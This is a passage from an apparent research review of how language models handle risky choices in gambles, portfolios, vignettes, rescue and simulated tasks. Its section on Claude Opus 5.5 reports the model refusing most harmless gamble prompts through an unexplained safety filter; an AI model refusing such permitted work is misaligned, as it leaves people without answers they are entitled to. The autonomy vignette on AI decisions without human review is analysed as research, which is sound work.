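| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Five of the nine models took different amounts of risk depending on the recipient, and all five took the least risk for a human. Of these five, Opus 5 took less risk with its own tokens than with another AI system's, while Kimi and Llama took more.

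Kimi is the third boldest of the nine models when it plays for itself but the most cautious when it plays for a person. The rank correlation between the first two columns is only about 0.31. With nine models, several of them tied, this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that models keep their order when the beneficiary changes.

The change may be appropriate, because a model that acts for a person should follow that person's attitude to risk, and most people are risk-averse. Kimi's CE of 7.76 tokens implies an r of about 0.27. The students in Holzmeister and Stefan's experiment had average r values between 0.39 and 0.84, depending on the task, and even 0.39 would put the CE at about 6.4 tokens. If those values apply to small sums of tokens, even Kimi, the most cautious model, treated the person as less risk-averse than the average student. GPT-5.6 and Qwen made exactly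 the same choices for a human as for themselves.

These scores therefore combine a model's attitude to risk with its beliefs about other people's attitudes. The experiment cannot separate the two, because the prompt includes no information about the person the model represents. Adding a sentence about the person's savings or past choices would show whether a model adjusts to individuals or applies one stereotype to everyone.

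### Tokens that buy something

The team then kept the gamble the same but gave the tokens a use. For the model itself or another AI, more tokens meant more GPU cores (processors that run AI models) or stronger steering of its future responses towards helpful and aligned behaviour. For a human, each token was worth $10.

Of the 42 comparisons with usable data, 20 showed a statistically significant shift after correction for multiple tests, 18 of them towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 was the only model that showed no significant shift. Most of the effects were small, and only two exceeded one token. Both occurred when Opus 5 was steered. Its CE fell by 1.06 tokens when it played for itself and by 1.18 when it played for another AI, which made it about as cautious for AI systems as it already was for people.

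When a person's tokens were worth dollars, Gemini became 0.67 tokens more cautious, Kimi became 0.39 tokens bolder, and Opus 5 did not change. Neither GPU cores nor steering affected Gemini's choices.

When a model responded differently to the two AI rewards, it was always more cautious about steering than about GPU cores. This difference need not reflect an attitude to risk. More tokens bring more cores or more steering, but the prompts give no exchange rate. A model could reasonably assume that the first few tokens' worth of steering provides most of the benefit. It should then prefer a sure 9 tokens to an even chance of 20 or none, even if it is neutral about risk.

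Mikaelson and colleagues also conclude that the beneficiary and the consequence have separate effects that add up. Gemini's CE falls by 0.39 tokens when a person replaces the model as the beneficiary and by another 0.67 when the tokens become money, for a total of 1.06. But the two steps would sum to the total whatever the data were, because the second begins where the first ends. To test whether the two factors interact, the team would need a condition in which the model plays to win money for itself, which their design lacks.

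### Portfolios and first answers

A model that explains its answer can use calculation to reach a risk-neutral choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, instead tested which preferences models show when they must answer immediately. The twelve models included GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several open-weight models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each question offered two investment portfolios, described only by their expected return and standard deviation. For example, one might return 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The model had to reply with A or B.

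The odds of a model answering "A" rather than "B" depend on the gap between two internal scores, called logits, one for each answer. A gap of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a gap of 0.7 means one is about twice as likely as the other. Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly from the open-weight models and estimated the odds for the five closed models from repeated answers. They asked each question with the options in both orders to remove any constant advantage of being listed first.

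They then fitted a simple formula for the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

All twelve models had a positive β, which means they were risk-averse; a β of zero would mean risk neutrality. The values ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral. For a portfolio with an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, the fitted formula gives a certainty equivalent of about 7.1% for Qwen and about −1.3% for Ministral, so Ministral would accept a small certain loss to avoid the risk.

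These values can be roughly compared with r. For an investor who puts everything they own into the portfolio, β is about r/200 when returns are modest. On that assumption, the twelve estimates correspond to r between about 0.6 and 2.3, well away from risk-neutral.

### Do the portfolio choices fit together?

Before accepting β as a preference, Buchanan and Foster checked whether the models' choices were coherent. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model preferred it every time. The models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Eleven models ranked at least 95% of the relevant sets of three portfolios consistently, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so for 86%.

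The models did much worse when the portfolios were identical, where an unbiased agent should choose A and B equally often. Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite almost always chose the same position. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58% to 42%.

The bias toward the first of two identical portfolios also affects choices between different portfolios, where it matters. In another test, the researchers swapped the two portfolios and counted how often the seven open-weight models chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs designed to be equally attractive, which are the pairs that reveal a model's risk attitude.

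The models also failed a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives. If an agent is twice as likely to choose A as B, adding a portfolio C that is worse than both should not change those odds. Buchanan and Foster score this from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds do not change. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 0.920, and Gemma 4 scored lowest, at 0.122, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds.

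This index makes indecisive models look better than they are. Gemma 4's scores respond very strongly to the portfolios, so its odds are usually extreme, and a fifteenfold change in them is equivalent to about 1.8 percentage points of extra return. Llama's scores respond so weakly that its small change in odds is equivalent to about 4 points. By this rough conversion, the irrelevant portfolio affects Llama, which has the best score, more than Gemma 4, which has the worst.

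Rewording the question also changed the estimates of β. The three prompts below contain the same information. The first is the main prompt, the second puts each portfolio on a single line, and the third replaces some words with synonyms, such as "choose" with "select".

| Model | β, main prompt | β, compact prompt | β, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
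| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the second most cautious model with the main prompt, the least cautious with the compact one and the most cautious with the synonyms. The rank correlation is 0.57 between the first and third columns, 0.14 between the first and second, and about zero between the second and third. Seven models are too few for precise correlations, but rankings should be most consistent across rewordings of a single task. The finding that models are risk-averse is more robust than their ranking because every estimate is positive, although Llama's 0.0002 is barely distinguishable from zero.

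Letting the models reason did not solve the problem. In a test with four of the open-weight models, β fell by almost half for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and rose by about a quarter for the other two, while the preference for a position grew stronger in all four. Being listed first influenced Llama's choices about as much as 4.5 points of extra return without reasoning, and about as much as 14 points with it.

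Qwen3-8B is the only one of the benchmark's nine recent models that Buchanan and Foster also tested. It is risk-neutral in the token game and in dollar gambles of up to $10 million, it is moderately risk-averse in the portfolio task, and it never takes the widest bare gambles. Within the portfolio task, it is among the steadiest models in the table.

### Described odds and past results

All these prompts state the probabilities or the standard deviation, but outside a test people often have only a record of past outcomes. Psychologists have found that people who learn about a gamble from experience choose differently from people who read a description of it. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) looks for a similar difference in 20 models and compares them with 360 people.

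They used three pairs of gambles, each with a version for gains and one for losses.

| Option A | Option B | Higher EV in the gains version |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | A (33 against 32.64) |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | A (4,000 against 3,500) |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | B (0.8 against 0.7) |

The prompt either stated the odds or, in a second condition, listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The models did not try the options themselves, so the second condition tests how they interpret past payoffs rather than how they learn by acting.

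A short record of payoffs can also mislead a model that averages it correctly. The EVs in the first pair differ by only 1%, and in 20 random payoffs the worse option will have the higher average almost half the time. The model may then choose differently than it would if it were given the odds, even though its attitude to risk has not changed.

Ge and colleagues measured how closely each model's choices, across all versions of the questions, correlated with those of an agent that always maximises EV. The leading reasoning models they tested (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5, and the correlation for people was 0.14. The researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from maximising EV, so the human correlation would probably be higher with more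 ordinary gambles.

When a list of payoffs replaced the odds, all the leading models moved away from maximising expected value. The shift was modest for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. People instead came closer to maximising expected value. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the list does not explain the shift.

Among reasoning models, mainly the leading ones behaved similarly in both conditions, although the abstract states this of reasoning models in general. Most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models changed a great deal, but they still stayed closer to EV maximisation than their conversational counterparts. Comparisons between versions of the same model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of this difference.

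The conversational models' choices also changed with the order of the options, whether the question concerned gains or losses, and whether it asked for an explanation. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most of the models closer to maximising EV. Asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of that improvement, perhaps because a model without training in mathematics writes more without calculating better.

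The curves that Ge and colleagues fitted to these choices are not reliable evidence of a change in risk attitude, because three pairs of gambles are too few to determine the curves' shape. In their formula, the value of a payoff is the payoff raised to a power, and a power below 1 indicates risk aversion. GPT-4.1's power rises from 0.79 with stated odds to 1.53 with past payoffs, which would mean that it switches from risk-averse to risk-seeking. But with stated odds, the choices of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, two small reasoning models, correlate at 0.98 or higher, yet their fitted powers are 0.85 and 1.33. The formula also allows for distorted probabilities, so different combinations of power and distortion can produce nearly the same choices. For the human participants, the power is 0.87 in one version of the formula and 0.04 in another that fits about equally well.

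## The same gamble in medicine, investment and decisions about AI systems

Token games and portfolio menus give a model little besides numbers to consider. When people ask a model about a treatment, a budget or an investment, the numbers come with duties, deadlines and people affected by the result. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote their even-odds gamble into thirteen vignettes, or short realistic scenarios, to test whether choices between bare gambles predict choices in such settings.

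### Thirteen vignettes

In six vignettes, the model plays a human professional, such as a fund manager or a transport planner. In the other seven, it plays an AI system, and the gamble affects its own resources, performance or freedom to act. As in the token game, the sure amount varies from call to call.

| Vignette | What the outcome measures | Even chance of | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Years patients live after diagnosis | 15 or 2 | 8.5 |
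| Investment | Annual return of a teachers' pension fund | 12% or 2% | 7% |
| Agriculture | Tonnes of grain per hectare | 7 or 1 | 4 |
| Transit | Years until a subway extension is complete | 3 or 12 | 7.5 |
| Education | Average test score | 82 or 58 | 70 |
| Conservation | Biodiversity index | 85 or 35 | 60 |
| AI: computing power | Teraflops | 200 or 30 | 115 |
| AI: reputation | User satisfaction out of 100 | 88 or 45 | 66.5 |
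| AI: energy | Megawatt-hours per day | 150 or 40 | 95 |
| AI: data | Accuracy of answers | 95% or 60% | 77.5% |
| AI: tools | Share of tasks completed | 92% or 50% | 71% |
| AI: autonomy | Decisions per 100 without human review | 80 or 10 | 45 |
| AI: reach | Million users per month | 50 or 2 | 26 |

The vignettes present neither option as the established one, because people tend to favour the status quo and models may too. But the names of the options still suggest caution or boldness. The transport planner chooses between SteadyRail and QuickBuild, and one of the AI systems chooses between TightRein and FreeRein. A model might respond to these names as well as to the outcomes.

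In the medical vignette, a policymaker recommends one treatment for everyone with a disease. The riskier treatment gives half of the patients 15 more years and the other half 2. Across thousands of patients, the average is almost certain to be about 8.5 years, so the policymaker is hardly gambling with the total. If a model chooses 8 years for every patient, that may reflect concern for those who would die early rather than a dislike of uncertainty.

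### Predicting a choice from bare numbers

The vignettes differ in both subject and numbers, so a model could score differently on two of them just because the numbers differ. To separate the two influences, Mikaelson and colleagues ran an anchor study, which measures how each model responds to numbers alone.

They began with the bare dollar gambles in which GLM-5.2 had responded strongly to the amounts. The sixteen gambles combined an expected value (EV) of $4, $20, $100 or $200 with a standard deviation of 15%, 40%, 70% or 100% of the EV. They again scored each model's certainty equivalent (CE) from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as risk-neutral.

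Next, they fitted a smooth surface to each model's scores to predict its score for any EV and spread within the range. They subtracted the predicted score for each vignette from the model's actual score and called the difference the context effect. A negative context effect means that the model was more cautious than expected from its response to the numbers alone. They counted a context effect as a shift only if it exceeded half a step between sure amounts after allowing for measurement error.

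For example, the reach vignette offers an even chance of 50 million or 2 million users. Claude Opus 5's surface predicts a score of about 0.44, or a CE of about 23 million. The model's actual score was 0.31 lower, so it would have traded the gamble for a sure 8 million or so.

This method assumes that a model treats teraflops or tonnes of grain like dollars. To check this, the team repeated the larger gambles with tokens. Six of the eight models with a usable surface made much the same choices in both units, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were closer to risk-neutral with tokens than with dollars.

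The method also corrects only for the size of the number in the prompt. It treats a 7% pension return like a $7 gamble, although the fund may hold billions. Several of these models become more cautious as dollar amounts rise, so part of the apparent response to the pension story may be a response to high stakes.

### How well the predictions did

The table compares each model's score on the bare gambles, at the smallest and largest EVs and spreads, with the effect of the added context. Besides the thirteen vignettes, the team tested eight versions of the token game, which varied who benefited from the tokens and what they were used for.

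| Model | Score on bare gambles | Effect of context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.43–0.48 | No shift |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | More cautious in the investment vignette only |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.48 | More cautious in the investment vignette only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.45–0.46 | More cautious in the investment vignette only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41–0.46 | More cautious in nine of thirteen vignettes |
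| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.31–0.43 | Closer to neutral throughout |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34–0.40 | Varies by scenario |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.16–0.34 | Closer to neutral in the token and AI scenarios |
| Qwen3-8B | No usable surface | Unknown |

The bare gambles predicted the first four models' choices well. But Mikaelson and colleagues contradict themselves about Sonnet 5, because they report in their comparison of model generations that the investment vignette shifted it too. If the vignette did not shift Sonnet 5, the model treated a gamble with a teachers' pension fund much like a $7 gamble, even though it gave up 24% of the expected value to avoid a $10 million one.

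Opus 5 became more cautious in nine vignettes and bolder in none. Its largest shifts came in the AI vignettes about autonomy, reach, energy and computing power. In the token games it always stayed within 0.04 of its prediction. Its choices for itself and for a person differed by 1.12 tokens, which is less than 0.06 on this scale, compared with a shift of 0.44 in the autonomy vignette. Testing Opus 5 on tokens, even with several beneficiaries, would not have revealed these shifts.

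By another count, Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in only six vignettes, where it gave up more than 20% of the expected value. But no sensible model could give up that much in the education vignette, because the worst score there is only 17% below the average.

Llama 4 Maverick moved the other way. It was less cautious than predicted in all 21 conditions, clearly so in 15, and it scored within 0.05 of neutral in 20. Based on Llama's written reasoning, Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that it guesses the decision-maker's attitude when the prompt leaves it open, and that a story makes this guess unnecessary. But the change of unit alone may explain much of the effect, because Llama's score rises by about 0.09 when tokens replace dollars, and its shifts were between 0.06 and 0.15.

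One way to predict a model's choices in the vignettes is to use its choices between bare gambles. A simpler way is to assume that it always takes the option with the higher EV. The two predictions are practically the same for GPT-5.6 and Gemini. The EV assumption predicts better for Llama, and for GLM-5.2 in the token and AI scenarios. Neither method predicts Opus 5's choices about autonomy.

Mikaelson and colleagues also summarise each model in a profile with three measures, including "level" and "transition". Level is the average score over the vignettes and token games, and it is below neutral for every model except Qwen3-8B. Transition describes how abruptly a model switches to the sure option as the sure amount rises. Most models switch abruptly, but Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek often switch gradually.

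"Domain sensitivity" is the share of clearly non-neutral scores that fall on the less common side of neutral. It is zero for every model, so no vignette turned a generally cautious model into a risk-seeking one. But the measure ignores differences in the degree of caution, so it doesn't distinguish Opus 5 from GPT-5.6. Opus 5's context effects average −0.09 but reach −0.44, so the average is a poor guide to its behavior in a particular job.

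### The pension fund

In the investment vignette, GPT-5.6 and Gemini gave up more than 20% of the average return to avoid risk, so their certainty equivalents were below 5.6% a year. In sample answers, both chose a guaranteed return of 5.5%.

The benchmark sets the neutral point at 7%, the average of the two rates. But the fund earns the same rate for ten years, so a dollar grows to $3.11 at 12% or $1.22 at 2%. The average is $2.16, equivalent to a steady 8.0%. A manager who is risk-neutral about the fund's final value would therefore turn down a sure 7.5%, and the benchmark would classify this as risk-seeking. A manager with log utility, who is risk-averse, would accept any sure rate above 6.9% and look almost neutral.

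When the risk-aversion parameter r is calculated from the fund's final value, a CE below 5.6% implies an r of more than 2. For GPT-5.6, the $10 million gamble implies an r of only about 0.6. Large stakes alone therefore do not seem to explain its caution with the pension fund, unless its answers reflect a much larger sum.

The models gave other reasons in their written answers. Opus 5 wrote that a pension fund owes fixed payments, that a shortfall would hurt teachers more than a surplus would help them, and that good and bad luck cannot average out over a single ten-year bet. It also cited the manager's duty to be prudent with other people's savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that human agents such as financial advisers and lawyers work under formal and informal rules about how to act for their clients. A model playing a fund manager may follow the rules of that role, regardless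 of what it would do with its own tokens.

A manager with a return target can also choose cautiously without disliking risk. Suppose the fund has to earn at least 5% a year to pay its pensions and nothing else matters. The sure 5.5% always meets the target and the gamble meets it half the time, so the manager should take the sure return. If the fund needs 7%, the sure 5.5% always fails, and the manager should gamble. Gemini used this second argument in one answer, turning down a sure 5% because pension funds usually assume returns of 6.5% to 7.5%. The vignette does not state a target, so the choice depends on the one the model assumes.

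Opus 5 also gave conflicting answers to the same question. In one reply, it took the sure 5% return, saying that an investor with an r of about 5 would do so. In another, it chose the gamble, calculating that even an investor with an r of 10 would value it at 5.9% a year. That figure is right for a one-year bet, but for the ten-year bet in the vignette it should be about 2.8%, well below the sure return. The text alone cannot show whether the calculation led to the choice or justified one the model was already going to make.

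### Autonomy for an AI system

In the autonomy vignette, an AI system works under one of two sets of rules. Under TightRein, it makes a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review. Under FreeRein, it makes 80 of every 100 without review if the level of autonomy turns out to be well chosen, but 10 if errors in the rules trigger a safety review.

Opus 5's shift of −0.44 puts its certainty equivalent barely above 10 decisions, the gamble's worst outcome. In one answer, it chose a guaranteed 14 decisions after calculating that FreeRein would allow 45 on average.

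This is extreme risk aversion on the benchmark's scale, but Opus 5 wrote that it does not value independent decisions for their own sake and that human oversight catches errors it might miss. It distrusted FreeRein because the rules might contain errors, and it considered the outcome with 80 decisions arguably more worrying than the one with 10. An agent that didn't care how many decisions it made, and only distrusted FreeRein, would choose TightRein at any level and get the most risk-averse score possible.

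A simple wish for less autonomy would produce a different pattern. An agent that wanted to make as few independent decisions as possible would take a sure 14 but refuse a sure 70, because the gamble averages 45. It would choose the sure option less often as the sure amount rose, and the team excludes such results.

The neutral scores also depend on a model's goals. When the sure amount was 34, GPT-5.6 and Gemini calculated that FreeRein averaged 45 and chose it. That choice reflects both an attitude to risk and an assumption that autonomy is something to maximise. The same problem affects the reach and computing power vignettes, where an AI system may have reasons not to maximise its number of users or its computing power.

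### A model that refuses

Mikaelson and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 5.5 because of its refusals. It refused every call in the simplest token game, where it played for itself and the tokens had no use. It refused 69% of calls when it played for a person, 70% in the AI vignettes and 33% in the human vignettes. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls on the same prompts.

The team's own details suggest that these refusals were a reaction to the wording, although the team describes them as extreme risk aversion. In the autonomy vignette, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. It also refused up to a third of calls for some bare gambles, and neither their expected value nor their spread explained which ones. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reason, so they may not reflect any comparison of the two options.

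Dropping the refusals would not solve the problem, because about 90% of the remaining answers in the autonomy vignette would come from the version with the sure option first. Showing the options in both orders would then no longer cancel out a preference for one position.

The missing answers also make the model's preference for the sure option uncertain. Averaged over both orders, Opus 5.5 answered about 55% of calls in this vignette. If 60% of those answers favoured the sure option, its share over all calls could be anywhere from 33% to 78%, depending on what the model would have chosen in the calls it refused. The CE is the sure amount at which this share is 50%. Because the range includes 50%, the experimenters could not tell whether the sure amount offered was above or below the CE.

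### Do newer models just maximise expected value?

Mikaelson and colleagues suspected that newer models are steadier because they calculate expected values and choose the larger. To test this, they compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. The table shows the number of conditions, out of 21, in which the context shifted each model. The last row is calculated from the totals for all seven families.

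| Older models | Shifts | Newer models | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 or 1 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 |
| Llama 3.3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6 together | 26 | Llama 4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 together | 39 or 40 |

Across all seven families, the share of usable conditions with a shift fell from 50% to 30%. The whole decline comes from the first four families. The number of shifts rose in the other three, so the trend towards neutral choices in every setting does not hold for all families. Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 are more cautious than their predecessors with bare numbers, so a near-neutral choice in a vignette now counts as a larger shift. Their results therefore do not mean that they respond more to stories than their predecessors did.

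The team then examined why models chose the option with the lower EV. Two language models from other developers classified the written reasoning behind 13,538 such choices, without knowing which model had written it. A third settled most disagreements. The older models had usually calculated the EV correctly and then given more weight to the scenario. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's lower-EV choices, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%.

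Newer models were more likely to rely on the calculation alone. When GPT-4o chose the option with the higher EV, its reasoning did not engage with the scenario at all in 35% of cases, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that models became consistent by acting on their EV calculations rather than by learning to make them, since older models could already do so. In the GPT family, more frequent calculation may also have contributed, because the share of answers that stated an EV rose from 54% to 94%.

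This is good evidence about what the models write, but written reasoning may not show what led to a choice. The comparison also leaves out the Opus family. Opus 5 is as recent as the other frontier models in the study, but it often calculates the EV and then decides against it, so newer models are not necessarily less responsive to the scenario.

A model can also be consistent without maximising EV, for example by never risking an outcome that triggers a stated consequence. Suppose a bridge closes if its safety rating falls below 50, and a repair has an even chance of raising the rating to 90 or lowering it to 40. A model that never risks closure will choose any guaranteed rating of 50 or more over the repair, even though the repair gives an average rating of 65.

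In three scenarios of this kind, the models' scores were well below neutral but moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 when the team reworded the prompt. In three others, where a low outcome meant only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, the scores moved by 0.15 to 0.24. The team suggests that a stated consequence leaves the model with one obvious rule to follow, while in the other scenarios it has to choose each time between maximising the quantity and being careful.

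For some vignettes, however, most of the change in the model's answers came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity. This instruction arguably changes the task, so a model that responds to it is not necessarily unstable. Six scenarios is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a model can give stable answers without maximising expected value.

The effect of stakes is harder to explain this way. A model that only compares EVs should be risk-neutral at any scale, but GPT-5.6 becomes cautious as the stakes rise. It also clearly departs from neutrality in the pension fund question. Gemini's exceptions include both of these and the token game in which a person receives dollars. These models may therefore maximise EV by default, but not when a lot of money, or someone else's money, is at stake. If so, tests with tokens would be least informative about financial advice.

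Even odds are another limitation because the EV of an even-odds gamble is the midpoint of its two outcomes. A model could ignore the probabilities, take any sure amount above the midpoint and still look like an EV maximiser. The written answers suggest that models do multiply by the probabilities, but only in this simple case. Stating the odds may also encourage the calculation, since the leading models Ge and colleagues tested followed EV less closely when the odds were not stated.

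### Choosing whom to rescue

In *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search*, Cohen, Littor and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI choose between two uncertain options with different odds. The models took the role of a commander after an earthquake, a wildfire or a chemical spill, and had to prioritise either 40 people with a 60% chance of rescue or a larger group with a 40% chance.

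The larger group started with 60 people, so that both options would save 24 on average. The researchers asked the models to divide seven priority points between the groups because this format reduced refusals. Since seven is odd, every answer favoured one group. After 50 answers, the researchers increased or decreased the size of the larger group, depending on which option had more points on average. They repeated this until they found the tipping point, the size at which the model began to favour the riskier rescue.

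For six of the eight models, the median tipping point over the three disasters was between 58 and 62, as close to equal expected values as the procedure could measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 74, so it favoured the riskier rescue only once that would save almost 30 people on average, compared with an average of 24 for the safer one. This corresponds to an r of about 0.34 if the model does not overweight or underweight probabilities.

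Most of Sonnet 4.6's answers split the points four to three, the weakest preference the format allows, but the preference was systematic. At five of the six group sizes tested between 60 and the model's tipping points, at least 40 of the 50 answers favoured the safer rescue. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median of 80, but its uncertainty interval runs from 62 to 80, so its caution is less certain.

In a second version, the prompt also stated how many lives each option would save on average. The model could already calculate this from the other numbers, but Sonnet 4.6's tipping point fell to 66, which implies an r of about 0.19. At the group sizes used in both versions, all four models that had chosen the option with the lower expected value more than once chose it less often when the prompt stated the averages. Sonnet 4.6's share of these choices fell from 29% to zero. These models either did not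 always calculate the averages or gave them less weight when they had to work them out.

A median near 60 does not guarantee neutral choices either. When the larger group in the wildfire had 56 people, the riskier rescue would have saved 22.4 people on average, compared with 24 for the safer one. Gemini 3 Flash still favoured the riskier rescue in 49 of 50 answers.

Cohen and colleagues did not separately test these models on abstract gambles, so their results cannot show whether a model that is cautious with money is also cautious with lives. Sonnet 4.6 was also risk-averse in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task, but so was every other model they tested. Many models may therefore be cautious with portfolios and near-neutral in rescue decisions, although the two studies used mostly different models.

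### Insurance and medical treatment

There is even less evidence on insurance. *InsurAgent* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to simulate which Americans buy flood insurance. The system retrieves survey data to estimate how often different kinds of people buy insurance, and uses the model's general knowledge to fill in details the survey does not cover. Its success depends on matching people's behaviour, so it does not measure the model's own risk attitude. No published study appears to compare a model's own insurance choices with a separate measure of its risk attitude.

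Such a study would be fairly simple. An agent with a CE of 8 in the 20-token game has an r of about 0.24. If the same r applies to insurance, an agent with $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50 should pay up to $5.35 for full cover, compared with an expected loss of $5. Researchers could offer the policy at prices from $4 to $8 in steps of 10 cents and see where the model stops buying. The prompt would have to state the agent's wealth. The test would also go beyond even odds, since most insurance covers unlikely losses.

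Evidence on medical treatment comes mainly from the single treatment vignette in the benchmark and a triage simulation in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026). A closer test of risk attitude would involve one patient instead of a population, because the uncertainty would not average out across patients. For example, a doctor might have to choose between a treatment that gives the patient 8 more years and one with an even chance of 15 or 2. The patient's wishes would also matter, and a model that ignored them in favour of higher average survival could be consistent and still give bad advice.

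## Risk-taking in simulated navigation, triage and investing

In the vignettes, context changed some models' choices even though the prompt stated the odds. Outside a test, a model often has to judge the danger itself. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, by Bowen Sun and colleagues, covers three simulated jobs that require this: flying a drone through wind, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and dividing money among three assets. Six models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) did each job 100 times, and 100 people did all three for comparison.

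Sun and colleagues conclude that most models keep the same rank, from cautious to bold, across tasks. Their data support this fairly well for triage and investing, but for navigation the conclusion holds only if one of the six models is excluded.

### Perceived danger and the response to it

A pilot who flies into a strong wind may have misjudged the wind or knowingly accepted the danger. The flight looks the same in both cases, but better information would help only the pilot who misjudged the wind. To distinguish these cases, Sun and colleagues ask each model to rate the danger from 0 to 100, then study how its decisions depend on that rating.

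Psychologists had already used this approach to look for a stable risk attitude in people. Weber and Milliman, in *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (1997), had commuters choose between trains with uncertain arrival times. The commuters preferred different trains when the options involved saving time than when they involved losing it. But their judgments of which train was riskier also changed, and most of them consistently preferred either the train they saw as safer or the one they saw as riskier. Mellers, Schwartz and Weber (1997), in *Do risk attitudes reflect in the eye of the beholder?*, found a similar pattern with gambles. The most common pattern of choices was risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses, but in both cases people mostly avoided the gamble they perceived as riskier.

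*A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) examined how far perceived risk explains differences in risk-taking between domains. In the study, 359 people rated how likely they were to do various risky things and how risky each one seemed. Differences between domains within the same person made up 87% of the variation in reported risk-taking. Allowing for perceived risk reduced this variation by 59%. Both ratings were self-reports, which may have exaggerated the link between them.

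### Three jobs and five categories

The drone starts at the left edge of a grid and has to reach the right edge in the same row. The model sees only the neighbouring squares and infers the wind by comparing the drone's actual movement with the expected movement. In triage, the model sees a patient's vital signs change over 9 to 12 time steps and can decide at any point. In the investing task, it sees 60 past price changes for assets with low, medium and high volatility.

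| Job | Danger rating | Decision | Source of the five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Danger of the flight, rated afterwards | Balance of vertical and forward moves | Groups of similar flights |
| Triage | Patient's risk at the time of the decision | Emergency Severity Index level, 1–5 | The five levels |
| Investing | Market risk, rated in the same answer | Share of money in each asset | Groups of similar portfolios |

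Category 1 is the most cautious and category 5 the boldest. For navigation and investing, the researchers pooled the decisions of all participants and used an algorithm called k-means to sort them into five groups around typical values. They ordered the portfolios by the average share in the high-volatility asset. They ordered the flights by a strategy index,

SI = ln[(V + 0.000001) / (H + 0.000001)],

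where V is the share of moves up or down and H is the share of moves to the right, counting only steps with wind. A higher index counts as more cautious. A flight with 4 vertical moves and 16 to the right has an index of −1.39, while one with 10 of each has an index of 0.

### From ratings to a risk attitude

For each model in each job, Sun and colleagues fitted an ordered logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of each category changes with the danger rating. If x is the rating divided by 100 and Y is the category, the formula is

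ln[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θₖ − βx, for k = 1, 2, 3, 4.

The left side is the log odds of choosing category k or a more cautious one. The four thresholds θₖ describe the model's choices when it sees no danger, and the slope β, which the researchers call risk sensitivity, describes how those choices change as the danger rises. A negative slope means the model becomes more cautious, and all the fitted slopes were negative.

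The fitted probabilities give an average category, E(x), for every rating. The researchers measure risk attitude by the area under this curve (AUC):

AUC = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx.

Because x runs from 0 to 1, the area under the curve (AUC) equals the curve's average height, which lies between 1 and 5. For example, if a model has thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3 and a slope of −4, its average category falls from 3.0 at a rating of 0 to about 2.1 at 50 and 1.3 at 100, and its AUC is about 2.1.

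The AUC weights every rating equally, including ratings the model never gave. If a model rates every patient above 40, the part of its curve below 40 is extrapolated but still makes up 40% of the range.

### Repeated runs

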